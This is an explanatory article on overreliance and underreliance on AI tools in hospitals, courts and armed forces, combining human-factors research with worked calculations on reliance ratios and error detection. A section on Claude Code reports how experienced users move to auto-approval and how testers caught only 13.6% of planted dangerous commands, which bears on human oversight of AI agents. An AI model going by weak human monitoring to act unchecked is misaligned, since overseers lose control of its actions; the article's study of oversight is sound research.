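# Scepticism and Overreliance When High-Stakes Organisations Adopt AI

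## What does it mean to rely on an AI tool too much or too little?

People rely on an AI tool when they act on its output in a decision that is theirs to make. A radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked a suspected tumour. A judge sees a computed risk score before deciding on bail. Each can follow the tool or override it, which means acting against its output, and either choice can be a mistake. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers in the field began studying the problem decades before today's AI tools, in work on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control systems.

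An organisation is high-stakes when its errors are serious and hard to reverse, and often harm people outside it. Hospitals, armed forces, courts, police forces and many public agencies fit this description. A court that detains someone because of a wrong risk score cannot give back the months in custody, and the detainee had no say in the choice of software. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, name healthcare, law and public administration among the fields where overreliance on AI has become a critical problem. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that several organisations in a critical sector may buy the same system, so one weakness can cause failures in many places at once.

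### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition fits pilots, who share the risk of a crash, better than doctors, who trust the tool while their patients are the vulnerable ones. A tool's trustworthiness is what it can actually do, which does not change with anyone's opinion of it.

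Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about a tool shape their trust, trust shapes what they intend to do, and circumstances determine whether they do it. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Another may doubt the system but follow it because the queue is long and there is no time to do anything else.

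Overreliance means acting on a tool's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite knowing enough to have spotted it. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right and would have helped. A doctor who ignores a correct suggestion after reaching the same diagnosis alone has not underrelied, because the suggestion would have added nothing. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. All three terms describe the outcome of a case and don't imply that the person was at fault, since they may have checked carefully and had no way of seeing the error.

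### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories that the field still uses. Three of them are *use*, in which operators voluntarily switch automation on or off; *misuse*, which means overreliance rather than malicious use and leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions; and *disuse*, which is neglect or underuse.

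They trace disuse mostly to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the condition being detected is rare. If a condition occurs once in 1,000 cases, an alarm that never misses it but goes off wrongly in 1% of healthy cases will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. The 1% error rate looks excellent on a data sheet, but staff on the ward stop listening because most of the alarms they hear are false. The designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition was.

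Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a task without due regard for the people who remain, who are left to do whatever the machine does not. Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. If they are right, the clerk who accepts everything and the clerk who ignores everything may both be responding to a designer's or manager's decision, and retraining the clerks will not help much.

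### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other sources, as when a pharmacist dispenses the wrong dose that the software proposed. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs that the software did not flag.

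Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has worked well so far. Researchers dispute whether it is separate from automation bias. According to Romeo and Conti, some point to different causes and situations, while others see the same mechanisms of attention and decision behind both. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably, which simplifies their review but loses a difference that matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. Complacency can go on for months without a bad decision if the tool makes no errors, so an organisation could find it only by observing how people monitor the tool. Automation bias appears in the decision itself, and it can affect someone who has the contrary evidence open on the screen.

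### Calibration

If people rely on a tool partly because they trust it, their trust ought to match what the tool can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. They call trust that exceeds the tool's capability overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper-mill operators lost the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

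Users need more than calibrated trust in a tool as a whole, and Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a user's trust changes with a tool's capability. If the tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and the user's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the tool (functional specificity) or to the tool's state at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

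A radiologist whose trust in a tool matches its overall accuracy can still trust it too much on some cases and too little on others. Suppose a tool reads 100 scans, 80 of adults and 20 of children, and gets 78 of the adult scans and 12 of the children's right. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A radiologist who expects that accuracy on every scan overtrusts the tool by 30 percentage points on children, where it is right 60% of the time, and slightly undertrusts it on adults, where it is right 97.5% of the time. The radiologist needs to know the error boundary, the line between the cases the tool handles well and the cases it gets wrong, because overall accuracy doesn't show where that line is.

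### Two ratios

To measure reliance case by case, experimenters usually ask participants to decide alone first, then show them the tool's advice, then let them decide again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets aside the cases in which the first answer already agreed with the tool, since nobody can tell from them whether the participant relied on it. Among the remaining cases, those in which either the person or the tool was right yield two ratios:

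$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user gives up a wrong answer for correct advice}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong and the advice correct}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user keeps a right answer against wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the user was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Underreliance is a shortfall in relative AI reliance, and overreliance is a shortfall in relative self-reliance. The same person can have both, so sorting staff into "trusting" and "sceptical" types is misleading.

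### A hundred cases

Suppose a reviewer and a tool judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Both are right in 74, only the tool in 16, only the reviewer in 6, and neither in 4. A reviewer who always accepts the tool's answer gets 90 right (74 + 16), and one who always ignores it gets 80 (74 + 6). A reviewer who could always tell which answer was right would take the tool's in the 16, keep their own in the 6, and get 96. They would still get the last four wrong, because reviewer and tool agree on the wrong answer and nothing prompts a second look.

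A realistic reviewer might accept the tool's advice in 12 of the 16 cases and resist it in 3 of the 6. Relative AI reliance is then 75%, relative self-reliance is 50%, and the total is 74 + 12 + 3 = 89. That is one worse than accepting everything but nine better than working alone, so the reviewer has good reason to feel that the arrangement works. Whether an organisation notices the shortfall or the improvement depends on the baseline it picks.

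How many of the six must this reviewer catch for the checking to pay? Write *a* for relative AI reliance and *r* for relative self-reliance. The number of right decisions is 74 + 16*a* + 6*r*, against 90 for accepting everything, so checking pays only if

$$6r > 16(1-a).$$

The left side is the number of the tool's errors that the reviewer catches, and the right side is the number of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. With *a* at 75%, the reviewer rejects four of the 16 correct outputs, so catching four of the six errors only breaks even, and the reviewer must catch at least five to improve on the tool alone. With three catches, the reviewer can wrongly reject at most two correct outputs and still improve on the tool. A reviewer who wrongly rejects six or more cannot improve on it, even by catching all six errors.

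This count gives every error the same weight, but errors in a hospital or a court seldom do equal harm. The reviewer removed three errors and introduced four. If the three were missed cancers and the four were unnecessary biopsies, the checking was worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's time, as long as a missed cancer does more than four thirds as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. An organisation has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before it can say whether its reviewers rely on a tool too much.

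Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a general bound for decisions with two possible answers. If a tool is right in a share *p* of cases, a user who follows it in no more than 2*p* − 100% of them cannot be more accurate than the tool. For a 90% accurate tool, that limit is 80%. A user who overrides 20 outputs in 100 can correct at most ten errors, because the tool made only ten, and the other ten overrides cancel the gain by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. The limit is tighter in the example above, because the reviewer can catch only six of the tool's ten errors, so twelve overrides at best break even. As a tool becomes more accurate, fewer overrides can be useful, and a reviewer has to choose them more precisely.

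### Why agreement with the tool is a poor measure

How often staff end up agreeing with a tool is easy to log, but it is a poor measure of healthy reliance. In the example, the reviewer's final decision matches the tool's in 93 cases, but in 78 of those (74 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong) the reviewer had already reached the same decision before seeing any advice. Only the 22 cases where they initially disagreed reveal anything about reliance, and even there, counting how often the reviewer gave way is not enough. The table compares the reviewer with two others who override the tool equally often.

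| | Correct advice accepted (of 16) | Wrong advice resisted (of 6) | Final agreement with the tool | Switched to the tool's answer after disagreeing | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 12 | 3 | 93% | 15 of 22 | 89 |
| Sharper reviewer | 15 | 6 | 93% | 15 of 22 | 95 |
| Poor reviewer | 9 | 0 | 93% | 15 of 22 | 83 |

An auditor who saw only the agreement rate, or only the switching rate, could not tell these three people apart, even though one of them improves on the tool by five cases and another does worse than it by seven. The range can be much wider with a weaker tool. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a tool that is right 70% of the time and a user who follows it 70% of the time. The final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which outputs the user follows. If the user cannot tell right from wrong outputs at all, the expected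 accuracy is 58% (49 points from correct outputs followed and 9 from wrong ones overridden), compared with 70% for the tool alone.

They do, however, use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to mean that, across all cases, a user follows the tool more or less often than it is right. By that definition, the reviewer in the example, who agrees with a 90% accurate tool 93% of the time, over-relies a little. Case by case, the same reviewer overrelied three times and underrelied four times. The case-by-case usage seems better for organisations that answer for individual patients or defendants.

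Experiments on explanations, meaning text or examples that accompany the advice to help users judge it, show how a single score can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and explanations made them more likely to follow advice in general, not correct advice in particular. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off. Explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that list the important features of a case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The sizes of these effects are uncertain (the 95% interval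 for the drop in self-reliance runs from 1.0% to 24.6%), but a pooled score could have stayed flat while both ratios changed.

### Why a trust questionnaire is a poor measure

A questionnaire measures an attitude, which only partly predicts what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a trust scale with their later behaviour. The correlation between trust and following the AI's advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. People with lower scores also made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A manager who took that person's low score as resistance to the tool would have overlooked how useful their checking was.

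Lee and See report an older, stranger result. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a complacency scale to measure people's general readiness to trust automation, then counted how many automation failures they noticed. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of the failures, and the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but they present this as a guess that needs testing. An organisation that had picked monitors with low complacency scores would have picked the people who missed more failures in this condition.

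Even if a questionnaire perfectly predicted how much people follow a tool, it would not show whether they follow it in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured this with behavioural data, and finds that researchers still have not agreed on common metrics.

The two ratios have limits in high-stakes work. Twenty of those 22 studies tested novices and only two tested people with experience of the domain or of AI, so they give little basis for predicting the ratios of a ward doctor or a desk sergeant. The ratios also require a record of the person's answer before they saw the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions have no such answer, because the advice is on the screen from the start, and that asking for one may anchor people to their first guess. Someone must also know the right answer, but Ibrahim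 and colleagues observe that a language model's output can be partly correct, or the question may have no clear answer. If a drafted discharge letter has nine accurate statements and one wrong dose, a doctor can correct the dose and sign the rest, but neither ratio accounts for this partial acceptance.

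## How do users learn from experience what a tool cannot do?

Users can learn which cases a tool gets right and which it gets wrong by working with it. They start with an expectation, see how a case turns out, judge whether the tool made an error, and decide what any error implies for other cases.

An emergency doctor whose hospital has bought a program to find fractures on X-rays might expect it to be good at wrists because the vendor demonstrated it on wrists. The program marks a boy's wrist as clear, and she sends him home. Ten days later he comes back, still in pain, and a second X-ray shows a break. She has to decide whether the program made an error, since some fine fractures don't show on a first X-ray and no reader would have found them. If she decides it did, she still has to work out whether it is unreliable on children's wrists, on fine fractures anywhere in the body, or in general.

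If the boy's parents had taken him to a different hospital, she would have learned nothing and would probably have kept counting the case as a success.

### What users expect before the first case

Users' first expectations of a tool come mostly from sales demonstrations, colleagues and the news. In *From Hype to Reality*, Lynch and Niss (2026) followed one airman's use of language models, the systems behind chatbots. They reported significant gaps between the capabilities companies show in curated demonstrations and what the models did in practice.

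General knowledge about AI also matters, but more of it does not steadily reduce overreliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to an algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. An organisation that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to AI could therefore move them from mild suspicion to overreliance. However, the experiment compared different people at one time, so it does not show that people pass through these stages as they learn. The participants were also members of the public, who may differ from trained officers.

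### Fifty cases without an error

Suppose a tool errs once in 100 cases, the errors fall at random, and the user notices every one. The chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is

$$P(\text{no error}) = 0.99^n,$$

which is about 61% for 50 cases. Most people who have used the tool 50 times have never seen it fail.

How long must a clean run be before the user can say, with 95% confidence, that the tool errs less than once in 100 cases? It must be so long that a tool with a 1% error rate would produce it at most 5% of the time:

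$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The user needs 299 clean cases, or about 300. Shorter runs rule out much less.

| Clean cases in a row | Chance of such a run if the tool errs once in 100 cases | Error rates the run rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | above 26% |
| 50 | 61% | above 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | above 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | above 1.0% |

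Even a tool that is good enough will often make an error within 299 cases. One that errs once in 200 cases on average, half the rate in question, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 299 without an error. If the tool makes one error, the user needs 473 cases in total, with no second error, to reach the same conclusion.

Two colleagues can also see a tool produce the same results and reasonably disagree about it. Suppose they both know that it errs in either 1% or 5% of cases. After 50 cases without an error, a colleague who began 50% confident that the rate was 1% should be 89% confident, while one who began 10% confident should be 47% confident. A manager would be wrong to treat the second colleague's remaining doubt as stubbornness.

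All of this concerns the tool's overall error rate, and its rate on children may be much higher. If one X-ray in 20 is of a child, 300 clean cases include about 15 children, and 15 clean cases rule out only an error rate above 18%. A doctor who reads 20 X-rays a day would need about 300 working days to see 299 children. Her department could reach that number much sooner by pooling everyone's cases, if somebody records them.

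### Outcomes that never arrive

The arithmetic assumes that users find out how each case ended. In many high-stakes jobs, they find out for only one kind of decision. If a judge follows a low risk score and releases a defendant who then disappears, the court soon learns of the error. If the judge follows a high score and detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. A judge who relies on experience will discover some of the scores that were too low but none that were too high, and will naturally conclude that the tool is too lenient, even if most of its errors are scores that are too high.

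Experiments can give users the feedback on outcomes that courts lack. In *The Confidence Equation* (*Journal of Management Studies*), Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and colleagues summarise six studies of corporate credit ratings. Over 30 rounds across three sessions, participants made an estimate, received an AI's advice and chose whether to adjust their estimate. They also saw how accurate they and the AI had been. Their first estimates gradually moved closer to the AI's, they relied on its advice more, and their accuracy rose. They still stayed too close to their first estimates, and those who moved further towards the AI's advice made smaller errors.

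So people do learn from complete feedback, but it is unclear whether these participants learned the error boundary. They may have learned only that the AI was better than they were. When an AI is better on average, moving towards its ratings in every case improves accuracy, even for someone who doesn't know which ones are wrong.

Some of them also saw the company's rating from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when its advice was close to that rating, and they fell back on intuition when the two conflicted. Checking the AI against a second source is sensible if the source is independent, but a tool trained on past ratings would tend to agree with last year's rating even when both were wrong.

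### Errors that pass for successes

A user can see an outcome and still miss an error in it. *Vibe coding* (2025), a qualitative study of people who program by conversing with an AI, describes a developer who accepted generated code with minimal inspection and whose trust grew as further outputs succeeded. Code can run as expected and still expose customers' passwords, and any output with such a flaw would have increased the developer's trust too.

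Missed errors make a tool look more reliable than it is. Suppose a tool errs once in 100 cases and the user notices only half of its errors. The chance that the user notices no errors in 50 cases rises from 61% to 78%, and a run of 299 apparently clean cases now rules out only error rates above 2%. To correct for this, the user would need to know what share of errors they miss, which they could learn only by having someone else check the same cases.

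The errors that users miss are unlikely to be a random sample. People notice absurd errors more easily than plausible ones, so they learn about the tool's absurd errors first. A tool that makes fewer absurd errors after an upgrade can seem to have improved far more than it has.

### From one error to other cases

How much a user gains from noticing an error depends on how they generalise from it. Suppose a tool is wrong in half the cases of one rare kind, which makes up 2% of all cases, and right in the rest, so its overall error rate is 1%. A user who identifies the rare kind can check those cases carefully and accept the others. A user who concludes that the tool is unreliable will check everything or stop using it, and someone who dismisses the error as a fluke will check nothing.

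Some patterns of error are easier for users to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) had participants judge whether objects were defective, with help from a simulated AI whose errors depended on features of the object. People worked better with the AI when few features determined its errors and when it erred consistently on the same kind of object. A slightly less accurate tool whose errors follow a simple pattern can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors follow no pattern users can see.

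With language models, people have to generalise across a much wider range of tasks. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 judgements in which people who had seen how a model answered one question predicted how it would do on another. Their predictions followed consistent patterns that would work for a person. For example, someone who can solve a hard physics problem can usually do simple arithmetic, but the same may not be true of a language model. The study found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a good answer to a hard question had made people too confident about easier ones.

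AI systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. Researchers call this uneven profile a jagged frontier. A failure on an easy task might damage trust more because it is more surprising. Two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) and by Raux and Dreyfuss (2025), found that people rate a system as less accurate after it errs on an easy task. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people's use of a tool changes in the same way.

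The 577 participants, all adults in the United States, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants predicted each result, earned $0.10 for each correct prediction, and then saw a summary. In the second part, they bid for the right to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with prompts of their own and a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them. They saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from them during this part.

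More errors led participants to bid less, with bids averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy tasks ($0.23) and those who saw them on hard tasks ($0.25, p = 0.16).

The bids fell less than the tool's success rate did. If people bid what they expected to win, the three average bids imply that they put their chance of success at 54%, 48% and 42% when the tool they had watched succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Participants may have doubted their own prompts, but the same proportional discount that turned 90% into 54% would have turned 50% into 30%, not 42%. Some of this caution is justified, because ten cases are few and anyone with firm prior views should adjust them only partly. Still, the results suggest that people adjust their reliance slowly even when an experimenter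 shows them every error and the total.

The lack of a penalty for easy-task errors is harder to interpret, because Anthis and colleagues compared average bids across all eight diagrams. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, so their average might be the same as that of someone who learned the opposite. The null result therefore can't show whether participants learned which diagrams the tool gets wrong.

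Participants' general expectations of AI fell more after easy-task errors, but their bids did not, so trust and reliance again changed by different amounts. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about $0.09 less after five easy-task errors than participants who followed the subject more. Perhaps those who followed it had already heard that AI fails at odd things. If so, new users in a hospital or police force may react more strongly to an error on an easy task than the experiment's average suggests.

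Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of a tool's frontier. Alignment is how well the frontier matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about where it lies. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it has superhuman arithmetic and no language, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. In the experiment, both error patterns were fairly clear because anyone could see how complex a diagram was. The researchers propose a follow-up in which errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, which they expect to reduce reliance more than a surprising but visible pattern would. Errors in medical or legal tools probably depend more often on something inconspicuous, such as which make of machine produced a scan.

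### When an update moves the boundary

Users learn the boundary of one version of a tool, and an update can change it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make a tool more accurate but its users less accurate. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 cases right, and an experienced user recognises the ten failures and handles them correctly without the tool, so together they get all 100 right. The new version fixes six of the ten failures but gets three other cases wrong that the old one got right, which raises the tool's accuracy to 93%. The user still handles the ten familiar cases alone and accepts the tool's answers on the rest, including the three new errors, so the joint result falls to 97.

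Updates also restart the count of clean cases. If a doctor sees five relevant cases a week and the tool is updated every 13 weeks, she sees 65 cases per version. Even if all 65 are clean, they rule out only error rates above 4.5%. She can carry over some of what she learned if she knows what changed, but suppliers of language models often change a system without any visible sign on the screen.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

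Users of real tools have months to learn the tools' limits, far longer than the hour or few sessions an experiment lasts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to have every action approved automatically. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

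People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. If a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop, they interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

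That would be a good sign if the experienced users were stepping in at the right moments, but the study doesn't measure how often the agent was wrong in the work users let through, or how often they interrupted work that was fine. Without both numbers, we can't tell whether experience made users better at judging when to rely on the agent or only made them rely on it more.

Interruptions are not a good substitute either. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to go on alone. Claude itself sorted the reasons. The rise in interruptions also has a mechanical explanation. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have little need to interrupt, while users who have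 switched approvals off can stop it only by interrupting.

Selection could explain part of both trends. The approval and interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who were disappointed with the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

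Anthropic, which also sells the product, concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang", and advises against rules that would require a human to approve every action. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive push a similar narrative. It reads the interruption figures less favourably, as a sign that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want an outside check on its interpretation, though it does not make the figures wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites a later test in favour of automated checks. In that test, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among routine requests, and the share fell as sessions went on.

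The closest thing to an accuracy measure comes from data on Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the models and the product also changed over the period, so the improvement can't be credited to what the staff learned.

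The same pattern also may not hold in a hospital. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, test it and compare versions before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an output may take as much expertise as producing it.

### Knowing the subject or knowing the tool

Knowledge of the subject may help users notice a tool's errors more than time spent with the tool does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. One of its illustrations is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but knows which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case the script mishandles at the end of the month.

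Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to get most of the benefit.

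The ratings are partly circular because a model inferred expertise from the transcript, and one of its signals was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. If the user missed a blunder by the agent, the user would look less expert and the session less successful. Still, the accountant's advantage is easy to believe, and a case from the US Air Force suggests the same thing.

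### One cadet's three months

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, describes how the cadet Joshua Lynch tried to build a battlefield application without any coding experience. He wanted it to recognise targets, manage surveillance and communications, and carry out strikes autonomously. Lynch used paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked them to write all the code. His mentor, Laura Niss of the laboratory's technical staff, tracked how his view of AI changed.

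After three months he had a prototype that analysed tactical maps and drafted mission-planning documents. He had spent most of the project learning the chatbots' limits and how to work around them. He found, for example, that they changed parts of the code unrelated to his request, and that he got better results by breaking a problem into small parts and steering the conversation back when it strayed. Experience corrected his expectations, but this took about three months of deliberate effort with a specialist available. A sergeant using the same chatbot alongside a full-time job would probably need longer.

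Lynch's ability to notice the AI's errors depended on what he already knew. He found AI a helpful tutor, but saw that it was inaccurate on topics he knew well. It was presumably also inaccurate on some of the topics he was using it to learn, where he knew too little to check it. He also did not realise that his finished application sent the documents to a Gemini model for analysis instead of processing them on his own computer, which is a serious security flaw when the documents are for mission planning. The application appeared to work, so using it would not have exposed the problem, and someone had to read the code to find it.

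Lynch and Niss describe the project as a case of trust calibration, but it covers only the experience of Niss, who co-wrote the report. He also measured how his perceptions of the chatbots changed over time and across updates, including how likeable, humanlike and intelligent they seemed. His ratings of Claude were steadier than his ratings of ChatGPT. The ratings don't show whether he ended up accepting the right outputs, and the missed data transfer is a reason to doubt that he did.

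### Plans and predictions

In the fracture, credit and coding examples, somebody could in principle establish the right answer. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that for some military uses nobody can. If a model labels a vehicle as a tank, a soldier can go and look, and developers can retrain the model if it keeps getting it wrong. But if a model proposes a plan of attack, the result does not settle whether the plan was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations.

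Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles have a right answer, which more data and computing power can help to find. Mysteries, such as what an enemy intends to do, have no objectively correct answer, so a record of past accuracy gives a commander little help with them.

This seems too strong for some predictions. A forecast that a convoy will arrive by noon is either right or wrong. If a tool makes hundreds of probability forecasts, analysts can check whether the events it rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Parts of a plan are checkable too, such as fuel needs and travel times.

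Whole plans, though, are hard to judge from experience, because users would have to compare the tool's plan with one that nobody carried out. Suppose a tool's plans succeed 60% of the time and a human staff's plans 50%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need nearly 400 comparable operations planned by the tool and nearly 400 planned by the staff. No army fights 800 comparable operations, and the enemy would adapt long before the end.

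Pfaff would instead have commanders ask whether their people, tools and data together fit the environment. At each decision cycle, they would assess whether this combination picks up relevant information, produces plausible explanations and revises them when conditions change. Staff can observe some of this, such as whether the tool's account of enemy positions changes after a patrol reports something different. But a language model can explain a bad plan as plausibly as a good one, and judging whether a revision was an improvement raises the original problem again. After two years with a planning tool, officers will have a strong sense of how good its plans are, but their experience gives them no way to check whether that sense is right.

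## Why do people follow a tool when it is wrong?

People sometimes follow a wrong output because they have no way to tell that it is wrong, like the officers with the planning tool. But they also follow wrong outputs when the contrary evidence is in front of them. In 1998 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and two colleagues reported an experiment with airline pilots in a flight simulator. An automated message warned of an engine fire, although the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

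A year later, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague gave students a simpler flying task with gauges that were always right. Half the students also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid changed how students used the information they had.

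*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably remove them, and that attention plays the central role in both. Later work suggests several other mechanisms, but the evidence for them is much more uneven.

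### Attention goes to other tasks

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do by hand. For example, a nurse with six patients attends to them instead of checking a monitor that has been right all week.

Following a tool without checking it can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a tool errs once in 100 cases, a check takes two minutes, and a check finds half of the errors. A nurse who checks every case then spends 400 minutes, nearly seven hours, for every error found. Whether those hours are well spent depends on how much harm the error would have done and what else the nurse could have done with the time. Staff often ignore instructions to "always check", perhaps because the instructions don't account for those other uses of their time.

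Romeo and Conti report that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it is more closely related to mental load than to the number of tasks. The harder an output is to verify, the more undue trust people place in it. A pharmacist can compare a suggested dose with a reference table in seconds, but to verify a summary of a 300-page file, a caseworker has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

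Attention matters even more when a tool fails by giving no advice. Wrong advice puts something on the screen that a user can question, but only someone already watching the underlying data will notice that advice is missing. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two failures in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. In their experiment, the automation performed correctly for a while, then failed for the first time by giving either wrong advice or no advice.

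### Rare errors are hard to spot

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. As a tool improves, it makes fewer errors, so watching it becomes duller.

Fatigue is only part of the problem. Even a reviewer who never tires should catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose each output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides every output that looks more suspicious than some threshold. If a needless override is as bad as a missed error, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

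$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-e}{e},$$

where *e* is the tool's error rate and *d* is the average difference in suspiciousness between wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations. The threshold is measured from the average correct output, and the formula assumes that impressions follow a bell curve.

With *d* = 2 and a tool that errs in 10% of cases, the best threshold is 2.1 and the reviewer catches 46% of the errors. With a tool that errs in 1% of cases, the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the reviewer catches only 10%. The reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones just as well as before, but most outputs that look odd are now correct, so overriding the tool at the old threshold would do more harm than good.

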